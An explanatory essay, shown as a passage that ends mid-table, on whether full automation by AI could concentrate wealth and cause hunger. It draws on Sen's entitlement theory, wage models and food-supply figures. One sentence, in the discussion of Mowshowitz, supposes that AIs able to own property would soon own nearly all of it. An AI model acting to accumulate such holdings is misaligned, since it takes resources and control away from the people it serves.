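# Could AI concentrate wealth so far that much of humanity is left without food?

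## The claim and the terms it needs

Several economists and journalists have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate most of the world's income in an elite and leave much of humanity short of food. "Elite" here means the small group that owns or controls most AI systems, the machines they run and the income these yield. The warning is about distribution. It could come true if most people's work lost its market value and somebody else owned whatever replaced it, even without a failed harvest or a machine rebellion.

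Work is central to the argument because most people depend on it for food. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which pays for work, and the remainder, which goes to the owners of capital and land. People without jobs, such as children and pensioners, live largely on relatives' wages or on transfers, meaning food, money or services they receive without earning them through work or ownership. Wages also fund many of those transfers. In a Guardian essay, *If AI makes human labor obsolete, who decides who gets to eat?*, Porter (2026) points out that labour income is the main source of government revenue in most advanced economies. If that income disappeared, governments would lose much of the money they could have used to help workers who had lost their pay.

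### Four steps

The claim is a chain:

1. Machines replace most human work.
2. The gains go to a few.
3. Those few lose both the need to provide for other people and the pressure to do so.
4. Food and other necessities then fail to reach many people.

The first step, in its strongest form, is full automation, meaning that machines can do every job as well as people at no higher cost. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across almost all mental work, is not enough for full automation, because if robots were still clumsy, people would be needed for physical jobs such as picking fruit.

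All four steps happening is less likely than any one of them happening. For illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. Each step's chance has to take the earlier ones into account because the steps affect each other. For example, workers whom no employer needs cannot usefully strike, so the first step makes the third more likely.

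Step 1 can fail because jobs are made up of many tasks. James Manyika of Google has argued, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, that automating a task is much easier than automating a job. Software can write up a nurse's notes, but somebody still has to turn the patient in bed. Porter concedes that similar fears have recurred since the Industrial Revolution, and that most working-age adults still have jobs. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that record. Earlier machines took over physical tasks and people moved to mental ones, but AI competes for the mental ones, and there may be no more advanced kind of work for people to move to.

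Even full automation need not enrich only a few. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, suggests that a government could give every citizen shares in the top AI companies, with no right to resell them, or could nationalise the companies and pay everyone out of the profits. The American economist Paul Krugman thinks that if AI had arrived in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and antitrust policy was firm, the damage would very likely have stayed limited. His claim can't be tested, but it implies that step 2 depends heavily on tax law and ownership, which vary between countries and decades. Krugman worries that AI is instead arriving in a country that is already strongly oligarchic.

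The third step requires people to lose both their economic and their political leverage over the elite. An elite that doesn't need anyone's work may still fear an election, a crowd or a rival. It may also simply not want people to starve.

On the fourth, Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to deal with economic insecurity, and that more productive technology makes the known solutions easier to apply. In an introduction, his editor, John Thomason, adds that most Americans have no job at any given time, and that whether society will act on what it knows "is another matter entirely". This returns the question to step 3, since the doubt was always about whether societies would act, not whether they knew how.

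The last step in the chain, people going hungry, already happens for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so hunger in a country is not evidence for the first three steps.

### How a person starves beside a full market

If machines could do every job, the world would presumably be rich, so step 4 has to explain how people could still go hungry. The usual way to explain this comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen. Osmani recounts that Sen caused a stir by challenging the common belief that famine meant a shortage of food. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, focuses on each person's entitlement, which is the food they can lawfully get by growing it, buying it, earning it or receiving it from someone else. A person starves when these sources together provide too little, however much grain the country has.

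Take a landless labourer who works six days a week for 10 coins a day. Grain costs 4 coins a kilo, so a week's pay buys 15 kilos, and his family needs 10. Then a boom in the nearby city puts money in other people's pockets, they buy more, and grain goes to 8 coins. His pay now buys seven and a half kilos. The stalls are as full as before and nobody has robbed him. In a lightly adapted version of Sen's notation, the most food he can command is

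$$F = \frac{q\,w}{p}$$

where $q$ is the amount of work he sells, $w$ the wage for each unit of it and $p$ the price of food. $F$ drops if he loses days of work, if the wage falls or if food becomes dearer.

The formula shows why cheap food only partly answers the worry about AI. If machines lower wages but lower food prices faster, $F$ rises and the labourer eats better. But if nobody hires him, $q$ is zero, so $F$ is zero whatever the price of food. The subsistence wage, which is the lowest wage that buys enough food and shelter to stay alive, lies between these two cases.

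The city boom in the example is what Sen calls a boom famine in his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*. Growth enriches one group, whose buying raises food prices beyond what another group, left out of the growth, can afford. His main case is Bengal in 1943, where people died in front of well-stocked food shops. AI wealth probably would not work this way through grain alone, since a few thousand rich people cannot eat very much, but they could outbid others for land, water and energy. Porter asks who would decide what share of the world's money, energy and minerals goes to expanding machine intelligence, and who else would have a say on agriculture or health care.

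Sen finds the same reasoning in much older economists. Adam Smith described a country where the demand for labour shrinks year by year. People from the better trades crowd into the worst ones, wages sink to bare subsistence, many find no work even on those terms, and "want, famine, and mortality" follow. Smith's account is close to the first and last steps of the chain, though it doesn't involve machines. In a speech he wrote for Parliament in 1822 but never gave, David Ricardo held that Ireland could have "a glut of corn, and a starving people".

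Walls and McKee (2026), in *Power and entitlement*, divide the ways people get food into exchange, production and transfer. Full automation could end exchange for anyone with only labour to sell. People with land can still grow food, and a peasant family that eats its own crop has a security that a factory worker lacks. But Walls and McKee argue that extreme inequality also concentrates land and drives smallholders off it. People with no land and only their labour to sell would depend on transfers.

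Sen offers a large precedent for that. He argued in 1981 that unemployment in Britain and America would have caused widespread starvation without social security, despite the two countries' average wealth. This is a strong claim, since families and charities would surely have fed some of the jobless. Still, transfers can keep great numbers of people without work alive, and national wealth may not be enough without them.

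The word "lawfully" in the definition means that a legal system allows something, without implying approval, so Sen's theory excludes looting and other illegal seizures of food. Sen also distinguishes starvation from famine deaths, many of which result from epidemics.

### Neglect, rationing and exclusion

People could go without food in an AI economy in three ways, which have different causes and call for different evidence.

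The labourer's case is an example of neglect through markets. Nobody decides that he should starve, but his income no longer covers the price of food and no transfer makes up the difference. To look for evidence of such neglect, we would compare wages with food prices and count the people who have no job, land or benefits. Sen distinguishes a failure of "pull", where people cannot pay, from a failure of "response", where suppliers do not deliver. Giving poor people cash is a fairly clean test of which failure occurred, because if traders bring food as soon as the poor have money, the problem was a lack of pull.

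Rationing of scarce relief occurs when someone tries to help but has too little for everyone, and so must choose whom to help. Triage, a term from military medicine, means sorting people or countries by priority for scarce help, knowing that some will get none. In the 1960s some writers proposed it for whole nations. Evidence of rationing comes from budgets, eligibility rules, and lists of people whom an agency counted as needy but did not supply. Each case requires asking what exactly is scarce, because a relief budget, which donors set, can run out while granaries are full.

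In deliberate exclusion, someone with power stops food from reaching people, so cash or a bigger relief budget is not enough. Evidence of it would include blockades, refusals of outside aid, laws that remove a group from the benefit rolls, and an elite spending more to keep food from people than it would cost to feed them. This is the most serious of the three charges and needs the most proof, because it requires evidence of intent, whereas neglect requires only indifference or ignorance.

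The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. A parliament that cuts a food benefit is rationing if it does so to save money, but excluding people if it cuts the benefit in a single province to break resistance there. Neglect starts to look like a decision when the powerful have known about it for years and could end it at little expense.

Two measures of hunger will help tell these cases apart. Undernourishment, the United Nations' measure of chronic hunger, means getting too little energy from food over a year for a normal, active life. Acute food insecurity is a lack of food severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods now. A family that eats slightly too little every year is undernourished but may never face an emergency. A family in a besieged town may have eaten well until last month, so a yearly average will barely reflect its danger. The two counts overlap, so adding them together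 would count some people twice. A slow fall in wages would probably appear first as undernourishment, and a blockade or a sudden end to benefits as acute food insecurity.

### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, gives the darkest version of the claim and hedges it the most. He calls it a "tail risk", an outcome at the extreme end of the possibilities, and asks readers to entertain it "however unlikely", but a few lines later he describes it as "increasingly likely". He gives no probability. In his scenario, AI concentrates the economy, elites stop depending on the masses and human skills decay, until most people are destitute "and possibly exterminated". The closest precedent he finds is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He also expects that output could shrink dramatically, so the most natural reply to the claim, that a rich world can feed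 everyone cheaply, might not apply.

Porter's essay, published on 23 February 2026, mainly complains that hardly anyone is discussing what to do if work disappears. He supposes that AI may well create enormous wealth, and he thinks the technical side of sharing it is manageable. He cites two economists at the University of Virginia, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who would tax consumption first and later shift most of the burden to capital. They also consider collecting taxes in company shares, so that the public's stake grows if AI is profitable. Porter's doubts are about power, because taxes would have to rise a lot over the resistance of the people who would pay them. Taxes in the United States come to less than 26 per cent of national output, 8 percentage points below the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and taxes on capital come to just over 2 per cent. Porter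 notes that President Trump, whose campaign had received nearly $400 million from technology magnates, withdrew in early 2025 from an international deal to limit tax avoidance by multinationals. He concludes that if the owners become as strong as they expect, the rest of us may have to go to them "hat in hand".

That describes people who are dependent and would beg to avoid starving. Porter's evidence shows how hard it is to tax American technology companies while most voters have jobs, but we can infer little from it about how the same voters would behave without jobs.

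In a third version, people still have food. Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, imagines a rich society with four classes. The bottom class is a "surplus population" with no jobs and nothing to do. The state keeps it docile with "bread and circuses", which here means a minimal benefit for life and cheap streaming entertainment. The second class is service workers whom AI cannot yet replace, who earn low to moderate wages and are under constant threat of falling into the bottom class. The third is people with high incomes from both work and capital, whom Milanovic puts at about 3 per cent of the American population today. The top class is the extraordinarily rich, perhaps thousands of people.

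Here the first two steps of the chain largely happen, but the third happens only partly. The owners no longer need the surplus population, but they have reason to fear it. Milanovic thinks that a surplus of 15 or 20 per cent of the labour force would already create political problems, and he doubts that the "techno-lords" would always act as one class. Some might lead the discontented against the others, as ambitious men did when the Roman republic fell. The people at the bottom have no work to withhold and almost no property, so their remaining power is the trouble they could cause. A lifelong benefit for tens of millions of jobless people would therefore support Milanovic's view and be strong evidence against Carvalho's.

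Milanovic limits the sketch to more advanced and richer societies, and supposes others might keep a more familiar class structure. That is a large exception for a claim about much of humanity. A state can hand out food only if it has the revenue to buy it, and a poor country whose workers lost their customers to foreign machines might have no AI profits to tax.

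## Economic models of wages and ownership under full automation

Whether workers would lose their livelihood to machines depends on how machines and people combine in production. Economists who model full automation mostly expect labour's share of income to shrink, in several models to almost nothing. They disagree much more about wages. For hunger, the wage matters more than the share, because a worker could earn a tiny share of an enormous economy and still eat well.

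### Why more machines have meant higher pay

Wages have risen for about two centuries while the stock of machinery has grown. The usual explanation is that workers and tools complement each other, so more of one makes the other more useful. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers. A person with two hands gets little out of a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, and hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful.

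The simplest production function that captures this is

$$Y = A\,K^{a}L^{1-a}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (tools, buildings and everything else productive besides labour), $L$ is labour, $A$ is the level of technology and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market employers pay what one more worker adds to output, which is

$$w = (1-a)\,A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{a}$$

A value of one third for $a$ is within the usual range for capital's share of income in rich countries. At that value, if capital per worker grows eightfold, the wage doubles and the income from each unit of capital falls to a quarter of what it was. Rich people who save and invest therefore raise other people's pay.

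If new machines can do a worker's whole job, they belong in $L$ rather than in $K$ with the hammers, because to an employer they are more workers. If seven of them arrive for every human worker while the factories and roads stay the same, $K/L$ drops to an eighth and the wage halves. The factory owners gain because they have eight times as many workers to choose from. If factories and roads then also multiply by eight, the wage returns to its original level. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether everything else can grow as fast as the number of machine workers.

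Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{percentage change in } K/L}{\text{percentage change in } w/r}$$

where $r$ is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, $\sigma$ is 2. In the function above it is exactly 1, and the two shares of income never change. To see what other values do, let capital start with a third of income and let capital per worker quadruple. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, capital's share falls to about 11 per cent, because the return on each machine drops faster than machines accumulate. With $\sigma$ at 2, it rises to 50 per cent. But the wage goes up in both cases, so a shrinking labour share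 does not by itself mean that anyone has become poorer.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Albrecht puts most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two well below 1. These estimates explain the past rise in wages fairly well, but they are weak evidence about machines that run without people, because they come from economies where nearly every machine still needed somebody to run it.

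### The machine's cost as a ceiling

If a machine can do a warehouse packer's job equally well for $c$ dollars an hour, an employer who can get the machine will not pay the packer more than $c$. She may pay him less if enough people want the job. In Sen's formula for the food a worker can command, $F = qw/p$, the wage $w$ therefore cannot exceed $c$, and the most food the packer can buy depends on how $c$ moves compared with the price of food $p$.

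The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the packer works eight hours a day and that a day's food for one person costs $4 when the machine costs $10 an hour. In one column, food prices fall in step with the machine's cost. In the other, half of the original food price, $2, covers land and energy and does not fall.

| Machine's cost per hour | Most the packer can earn in a day | Days of food this buys if food prices fall equally | Days of food this buys if land and energy stay at $2 |
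|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $80.00 | 20 | 20 |
| $1.00 | $8.00 | 20 | 3.6 |
| $0.10 | $0.80 | 20 | 0.4 |

If food gets cheaper as fast as labour does, the packer can eat exactly as before even after his pay falls by 99 per cent. If land and energy prices stay the same, he can no longer feed himself once the machine costs less than about 26 cents an hour, or a family of four once it costs less than about $1.11. The owners of machines may also bid for land and energy. If their bids double that part of the food bill to $4, a day's pay at $1 an hour buys 1.9 days of food instead of 3.6.

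One part of $c$ is falling very fast. A September 2026 report in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that pace, a task that costs $10 now would cost about 80 cents in a year. But Epoch measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, and a machine that replaces a packer also needs arms and motors. The supply of AI labour is also still limited. Another Epoch report, from October 2026, estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. The world has more than three billion workers. As long as buyers compete for a limited number of the best agents, the price of an agent can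 stay well above what it costs to run.

### Whether pay would keep its value

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, thinks workers as a group need not lose, because computing power ("compute") is scarce. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AGI arrives, that compute grows without limit, and that enough compute can do any task, including physical work and therapy. At any moment, though, compute is finite. A person who does a task frees some of it for another use, and her wage matches what that compute earns there. If an accountant's job takes 40 units of compute, and each unit could earn 50 cents an hour elsewhere, the accountant earns $20 an hour.

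In the simplest version of his model, output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + S)$$

where $Q$ is all the compute in the economy, $S$ is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and $A$ is what a unit of compute produces. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output. Here they merely add up. Workers receive $A \times S$ however large $Q$ becomes, so their share of income is $S/(Q+S)$. If $S$ is 40 and $Q$ is 60, the labour share is 40 per cent. If $Q$ grows to 3,960, the share is 1 per cent, and workers take home the same amount as before.

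The share could take a while to fall. Restrepo uses estimates that all the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, which puts eight billion brains at roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$. If software needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to 10 million to match all human brains. Software may need far less. Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second.

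Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. He imagines sending a small part of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they could produce what they used to. If an efficient economy doesn't send them there, they must already be adding at least as much where they are. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because people in the zone would have to bid for them against the AGI economy. Farmers there, for example, would need to compete for land.

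Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and rents from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that we own those resources just as we own our labour. Humanity as a whole does own them, but that doesn't help a labourer who owns only his labour and pays rent to someone else.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, of Columbia University, also raise concerns about land and minerals in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). In their model with only capital and labour, workers gain in the long run, provided savers keep requiring the same return. Better machines make investment more profitable, so owners invest until the return falls back to its usual level, and the rest of the income goes to workers. If the economy also needs a resource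 that nobody can make more of, its owners may take the whole gain and some of the workers' old income too. In the extreme case where capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the owners of natural resources receive all the gains from higher productivity.

Workers can lose in the short run even if land is not scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz represent automation as a rise in $a$, the exponent on capital in the production function. This raises pay by increasing output but lowers it by displacing workers. With $a$ at one third and a ratio of capital to labour of 3 in the model's units, raising $a$ by one hundredth lifts output by about 1.1 per cent and cuts total pay by about 0.4 per cent. With a ratio of 6, the same change raises pay by about 0.3 per cent. In this model, automation hurts workers when capital is not yet very abundant, so the risk to them would come in the early stages.

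Matthew Barnett takes the scarcity argument furthest. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to the production function. With $N$ for land and other resources that investment cannot expand, it becomes

$$Y = A\,K^{a}L^{b}N^{g}, \qquad a+b+g=1$$

If capital and labour, counting machine workers, both grow by a factor of $s$ while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of $s^{-g}$, where $g$ is land's share of income. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income going to natural resources at only about 5 per cent. With $g$ at 0.05, a thousandfold expansion lowers the wage by 29 per cent, which a 41 per cent improvement in technology would offset. With $g$ at 0.2, the same expansion lowers the wage by three quarters.

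On today's numbers, land looks like a slow threat to wages, but there are two reasons to be cautious about this. The formula assumes that the share going to resources never changes, whereas Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Growing rice also takes far more land per dollar than running software, so wages could buy as much software as before but less rice, and an average real wage would hide the difference.

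Barnett also describes a quicker way for wages to fall, as in the eightfold example above, where they halve. AI hardware can multiply much faster than railways and factories, so machine workers could crowd into the existing ones before anybody builds more. He thinks faster invention may well outweigh this effect for many years. In the long run he expects invention to slow, because growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

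Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below the subsistence wage at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and roughly 2 in 3 before 2125. He calls these guesses, and the model does not generate them. The model does explain why pay could stay below subsistence. In an economy made up only of people, starvation eventually shrinks the workforce and wages recover, which put a floor under wages for thousands of years. This mechanism stops working when machines can fill every vacancy, because the floor then becomes the cost of powering a machine. Barnett says he is not predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

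Wages might also rise for some time before falling. According to a summary of a talk by Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, he expects that automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold, after which they would suddenly collapse. While some essential tasks still need people, cheap machines make those tasks more valuable, and the people who do them earn more. This premium disappears once machines can do the last of these tasks. Restrepo finds the same drop for each group of workers when software ability limits automation, but total wages rise smoothly when compute is the limit. A few years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence of which path the economy was on.

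### Countries that live by selling labour

Korinek and Stiglitz describe a country that owns little capital, exports simple goods such as textiles and imports food. If machines elsewhere halve the price of a shirt while the price of rice stays the same, a shipment of shirts buys half as much rice as before. They write that if the population already lives close to subsistence, this could push unskilled workers' incomes below that level and cause "widespread misery". Oil exporters that import their food face a similar danger from energy-saving technology.

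This is the most direct path from AI to hunger in any of these models. It requires enough automation in one export industry, not full automation, and it happens while the world as a whole gets richer. The usual remedy is to tax the winners and pay the losers, but here they live in different countries. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system of world government exists to make such payments, and that governments mainly look after their own citizens.

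Poor countries could also lose their best chance of growing. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about the past 75 years, because they had much underused labour that they could make productive by importing equipment and know-how. Once machines can replace labour, a large workforce no longer attracts investment. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

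Natural resources would help some poor countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But if resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, the poorest countries would have a small share even if they owned all of them, and foreigners already own about half of South Africa's. A small share of a much larger world economy might still buy plenty of food. The end of catch-up growth would therefore mainly affect poor countries' relative incomes, but it could cause hunger in countries whose export earnings fell in absolute terms.

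Korinek and Stiglitz do not treat any of this as settled. They think some countries, such as China, have changed enough to be among the winners. They also note that some technology raises the demand for workers, and that poorer countries could adapt inventions to have this effect. A tool that helps a nurse or farmer do more might be one example.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists answer this argument with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage: even if machines are better at everything, people should do what they are relatively least bad at and trade. The principle is correct, but it guarantees little, as a small example shows.

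Suppose an AI system can write 60 reports or check 600 invoices in an hour, and a clerk can write 1 report or check 30 invoices. The AI gives up 10 invoices for each report it writes, while the clerk gives up 30, so both sides can gain if she checks invoices. But the 30 invoices she checks in an hour would take the AI only three minutes. She has a job whether an hour of AI time rents for $100 or $2, but her hour is worth at most $5 in the first case and 10 cents in the second.

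Barnett also argues that a job can always exist at a low enough wage, but that comparative advantage allows for wages too low to buy food. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't even guarantee people a task that only they do, because when one trading partner is enormous, it may produce both goods, and its costs set the price. His hopeful result about wages comes from the scarcity of compute, which accounts for the difference between $100 and $2 in the clerk's case.

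Gains from trade are also gains compared with not trading. A peasant who can grow her own food will sell her labour to the machine economy only if the deal leaves her better off, so trade can't starve her as long as she keeps her land. This reasoning doesn't protect people who couldn't live without trading, such as a clerk in a rented flat, and they make up most of the people at risk.

### Work that people want from people

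Some work might keep its price because buyers want a human to do it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes this case in *AI and the Human Condition*, his January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel. He expects people to go on preferring human art, human company and human podcasters, and thinks that robot-made abundance will make human work more desirable. He also cites the shift out of agriculture, which employed 81 per cent of the American population in 1810 and employs about 1 per cent today. Food became cheap, and people moved into far better-paid jobs that nobody could have imagined.

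Buyers' preference for human workers could keep some wages above the ceiling. If a family will accept only a human carer for their grandmother, no machine can do the job "as well", so automation is not full in the sense that matters here. The 2026 interview *What remains scarce after AGI*, with Trammell and the Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas, discusses a "relational sector" of this kind as something that might stay scarce. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked one. He is probably right about medicine, but it is less clear that the assumption holds for wedding singers or football teams.

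It is harder to say how many people such work could feed. Podcasting is a poor model for mass employment because one host can entertain a million listeners. Care, teaching and hospitality would employ many more people, but their customers would need money, and if income came mostly from capital, much of the demand would come from capital owners. Carers and entertainers paid by a rich minority could eat well, but their income would depend on that minority's tastes. Workers in poor countries, far from the rich customers, would have trouble selling them in-person services.

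The farming example is open to Carvalho's doubt about whether displaced workers would have another kind of work to move to. Thompson is right that nobody in 1810 could have named the jobs to come, so our failure to imagine new jobs now is weak evidence that none will appear. But if machines can learn each new job as quickly as people can, inventing more jobs doesn't raise the most that workers can earn.

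### Who owns the machines

If wages are a trivial part of income, income is distributed the way ownership is. Economists often measure inequality in both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

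If everyone's wealth were held as shares in the same fund, full automation would push the Gini coefficient for income, a measure of inequality, from 0.42 towards 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in houses, and an ordinary house in Kansas City produces nothing useful to a robot economy.

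Compounding would then widen the gap. Rich people tend to save more, and they can get into investments that are closed to others, such as young private companies. If one family reinvests everything at 10 per cent a year and another at 8 per cent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's will grow two and a half times over 50 years. Today a talented person from a poor family can close some of the gap by earning a high salary or founding a company. When AI does the work and founds the companies, people can no longer catch up this way, and a family that squanders its fortune can hardly ever rebuild it. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would end up with the families and funds that started out richest and saved most.

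Their conclusion depends on the labour share going to zero, and Albrecht doubts that it would. For that to happen, capital would have to keep earning more than savers demand, however much of it had already accumulated. AI hardware loses its value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want a further 3 per cent, new machines must always return at least 33 per cent a year. If the return ever drops below that, investment levels off, perhaps with 70 per cent of income going to capital instead of all of it. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent while output grew fivefold, total pay would be two and a half times what it is now.

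Albrecht accepts that labour's share of income could reach zero if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, but he overstates the result by calling labour worthless in that case. In Restrepo's model, machines can replace everyone, yet a worker still earns what the replacement would cost. Labour's share falls to zero in that model because capital grows.

He also argues that taxing capital will lower wages, because savers who insist on a certain after-tax return will build fewer machines, leaving workers with less equipment. That is a serious objection to the tax while most people live on wages, but for someone who no longer has a wage, what matters is who receives the revenue.

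Other critics doubt the assumptions about the world more than the economics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but lists further premises that they leave unstated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and still be able to manage it, the law must protect property on any scale, and governments must be able to tax the owners. He finds this combination implausible in a world where AI outthinks everyone, and expects that if AIs could own property, they would soon own nearly all of it. Thompson also thinks our idea of property would shift. People without property might then gain a right to a share of the output, but smallholders and pensioners might lose what they had.

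### Living on something other than a wage

A person's food does not have to come out of wages, and Sen's formula needs only a small extension to allow for that:

$$F = \frac{q\,w + d + t}{p} + h$$

Here $d$ is income from property, $t$ is transfers and $h$ is food the household grows itself. A low $w$ leads to hunger only if the other terms are small too. The packer whose machine rival costs 10 cents an hour earns 80 cents a day and needs $2.02 a day for food. Shares worth about $8,900 that paid 5 per cent a year would cover the gap. In *Life after work* (2025), published by their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become far better off, because wages are only one source of income.

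That is convincing for people who own a reasonable amount. But a quarter of Americans would start with no $d$, and the proportion is likely to be higher in poor countries. Thompson suggests that ownership may not matter, since if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything. But even if robots could make enough for everyone, their owners might not have them make it for people who cannot pay. Korinek warns in his talk that even cheap resources have prices. Mowshowitz, who is generally friendly to markets, says that prices can fall and quality can rise and "anyone without enough capital starves anyway", unless somebody provides for them.

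He also thinks that in such a rich world, a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable, if the government could still enforce it. People who owned nothing when full automation arrived would have the most reason to want that tax. Their wages would barely buy food, so they could not save enough to become owners afterwards and would depend almost entirely on $t$.

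## How much food there is and what feeding everyone would cost

People who depend on transfers need food to be available at a price somebody can pay. The world's food supply currently exceeds what people need by about 29 per cent. In 2023, an average of 3,016 kilocalories per person per day was available, according to *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A representative person needs about 2,330, the benchmark in FAO's *Monitoring the cost and affordability of healthy diets for policy action*.

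"Available" means that the food reached shops and kitchens. Shops, restaurants and households then throw away about 19 per cent of it, according to a UN estimate for 2022 reported in Global Issues' *With 783 million people going hungry, a fifth of all food goes to waste* (2024). If they wasted calories at the same rate, 2,443 kilocalories would be left, only 5 per cent more than people need. The true margin is probably wider, because the estimate measures weight and much of the waste is watery fruit and vegetables. In Africa, where the supply is 2,556 kilocalories, the same deduction leaves about 2,070, which is too little even if everyone got an equal share.

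The food that hungry people lack is equal to a small share of the world's supply. The UN counts 645 million undernourished people. If each lacked 500 kilocalories a day, which is probably too high, their combined shortfall would be about 1.3 per cent of the supply.

### Where the crops go

The world's cropland could also feed more people than it does now. In Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?*, Paul West and two colleagues report how the world used the calories its cropland produced in 2020. People ate 45 of every 100 calories directly. Livestock ate 40, which yielded 5 as meat, milk and eggs. The remaining 15 went into biofuels and other non-food products.

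The crops contained enough calories to feed 14.5 billion people, but only half of those calories became food. That half could feed 7.25 billion people, fewer than the 8.2 billion alive, and fish and grazing animals supply some of the rest. It is true that we grow enough for everyone, but partly because that count includes grain now used for animal feed and car fuel.

Meat accounts for most of the loss. A calorie of milk takes 2.5 calories of feed, a calorie of chicken or pork 8 to 10, and a calorie of beef 33. Someone who eats an extra 100 kilocalories of beef a day uses up 3,300 kilocalories of feed, more than an average person's entire daily food supply. If AI enriched two billion people and left out the rest, the two billion could raise the price of grain considerably just by eating more beef, which a few thousand rich people could not do.

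People directly eat 84 per cent of the crop calories grown in India, but 23 per cent of those grown in the United States. In 2020, American farmers grew 35 per cent of their corn for feed, 31 per cent for biofuel and less than 2 per cent for people to eat as corn, according to World Resources Institute's *The World Is Growing More Crops — but Not for Food*. FAO finds that 45 per cent of the world's vegetable oil now has non-food uses, while people use 42 per cent directly as food.

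FAO (2025) estimates that another 13.3 per cent of food production is lost between harvest and retail, and that the share is 23 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. The figure of 3,016 kilocalories already excludes these losses, so reducing them would increase the supply.

Crops grown for feed and fuel are a large reserve of food. West and his colleagues calculate that if people in richer countries cut their beef to about one hamburger a week and replaced the rest with chicken, they would free enough calories to feed 850 million people. Replacing it with lentils would free enough for 1.2 billion. Both figures exceed the number of hungry people, though someone would still have to buy the freed grain.

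### The bill

The UN's 2026 hunger report, which WHO (2026) wrote with four other agencies, puts the average cost of a healthy diet at 4.28 PPP dollars per person per day. A PPP dollar, short for purchasing power parity, buys in any country what a dollar buys in the United States. About 2.69 billion people could not afford that diet in 2025. Buying all of it for all of them would cost

$$4.28 \times 365 \times 2.69\ \text{billion} \approx \$4.2\ \text{trillion a year}$$

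World output is roughly $200 trillion in PPP dollars, so the bill comes to about 2.1 per cent of it. This is an upper limit, because nearly all of these people already buy or grow part of the food they need. If they cover half of their needs on average, the remaining cost is about 1 per cent of world output.

Full automation could remove the wages of people who now eat well, so many more people might need to be fed. The table therefore includes everyone alive. It also includes a diet that supplies only calories, which cost $0.83 a day in 2017 according to *Herforth et al., 2022*, or about $1.20 now if its price has risen as fast as that of the healthy diet. The last row adds other basic needs by assuming, as researchers did for 2017, that food can take up 52 per cent of a person's income.

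| What somebody pays for | Yearly cost, PPP dollars | Share of output today | If output were ten times larger | If output halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories only, for the 645 million hungry | $0.28 trillion | 0.14% | 0.014% | 0.28% |
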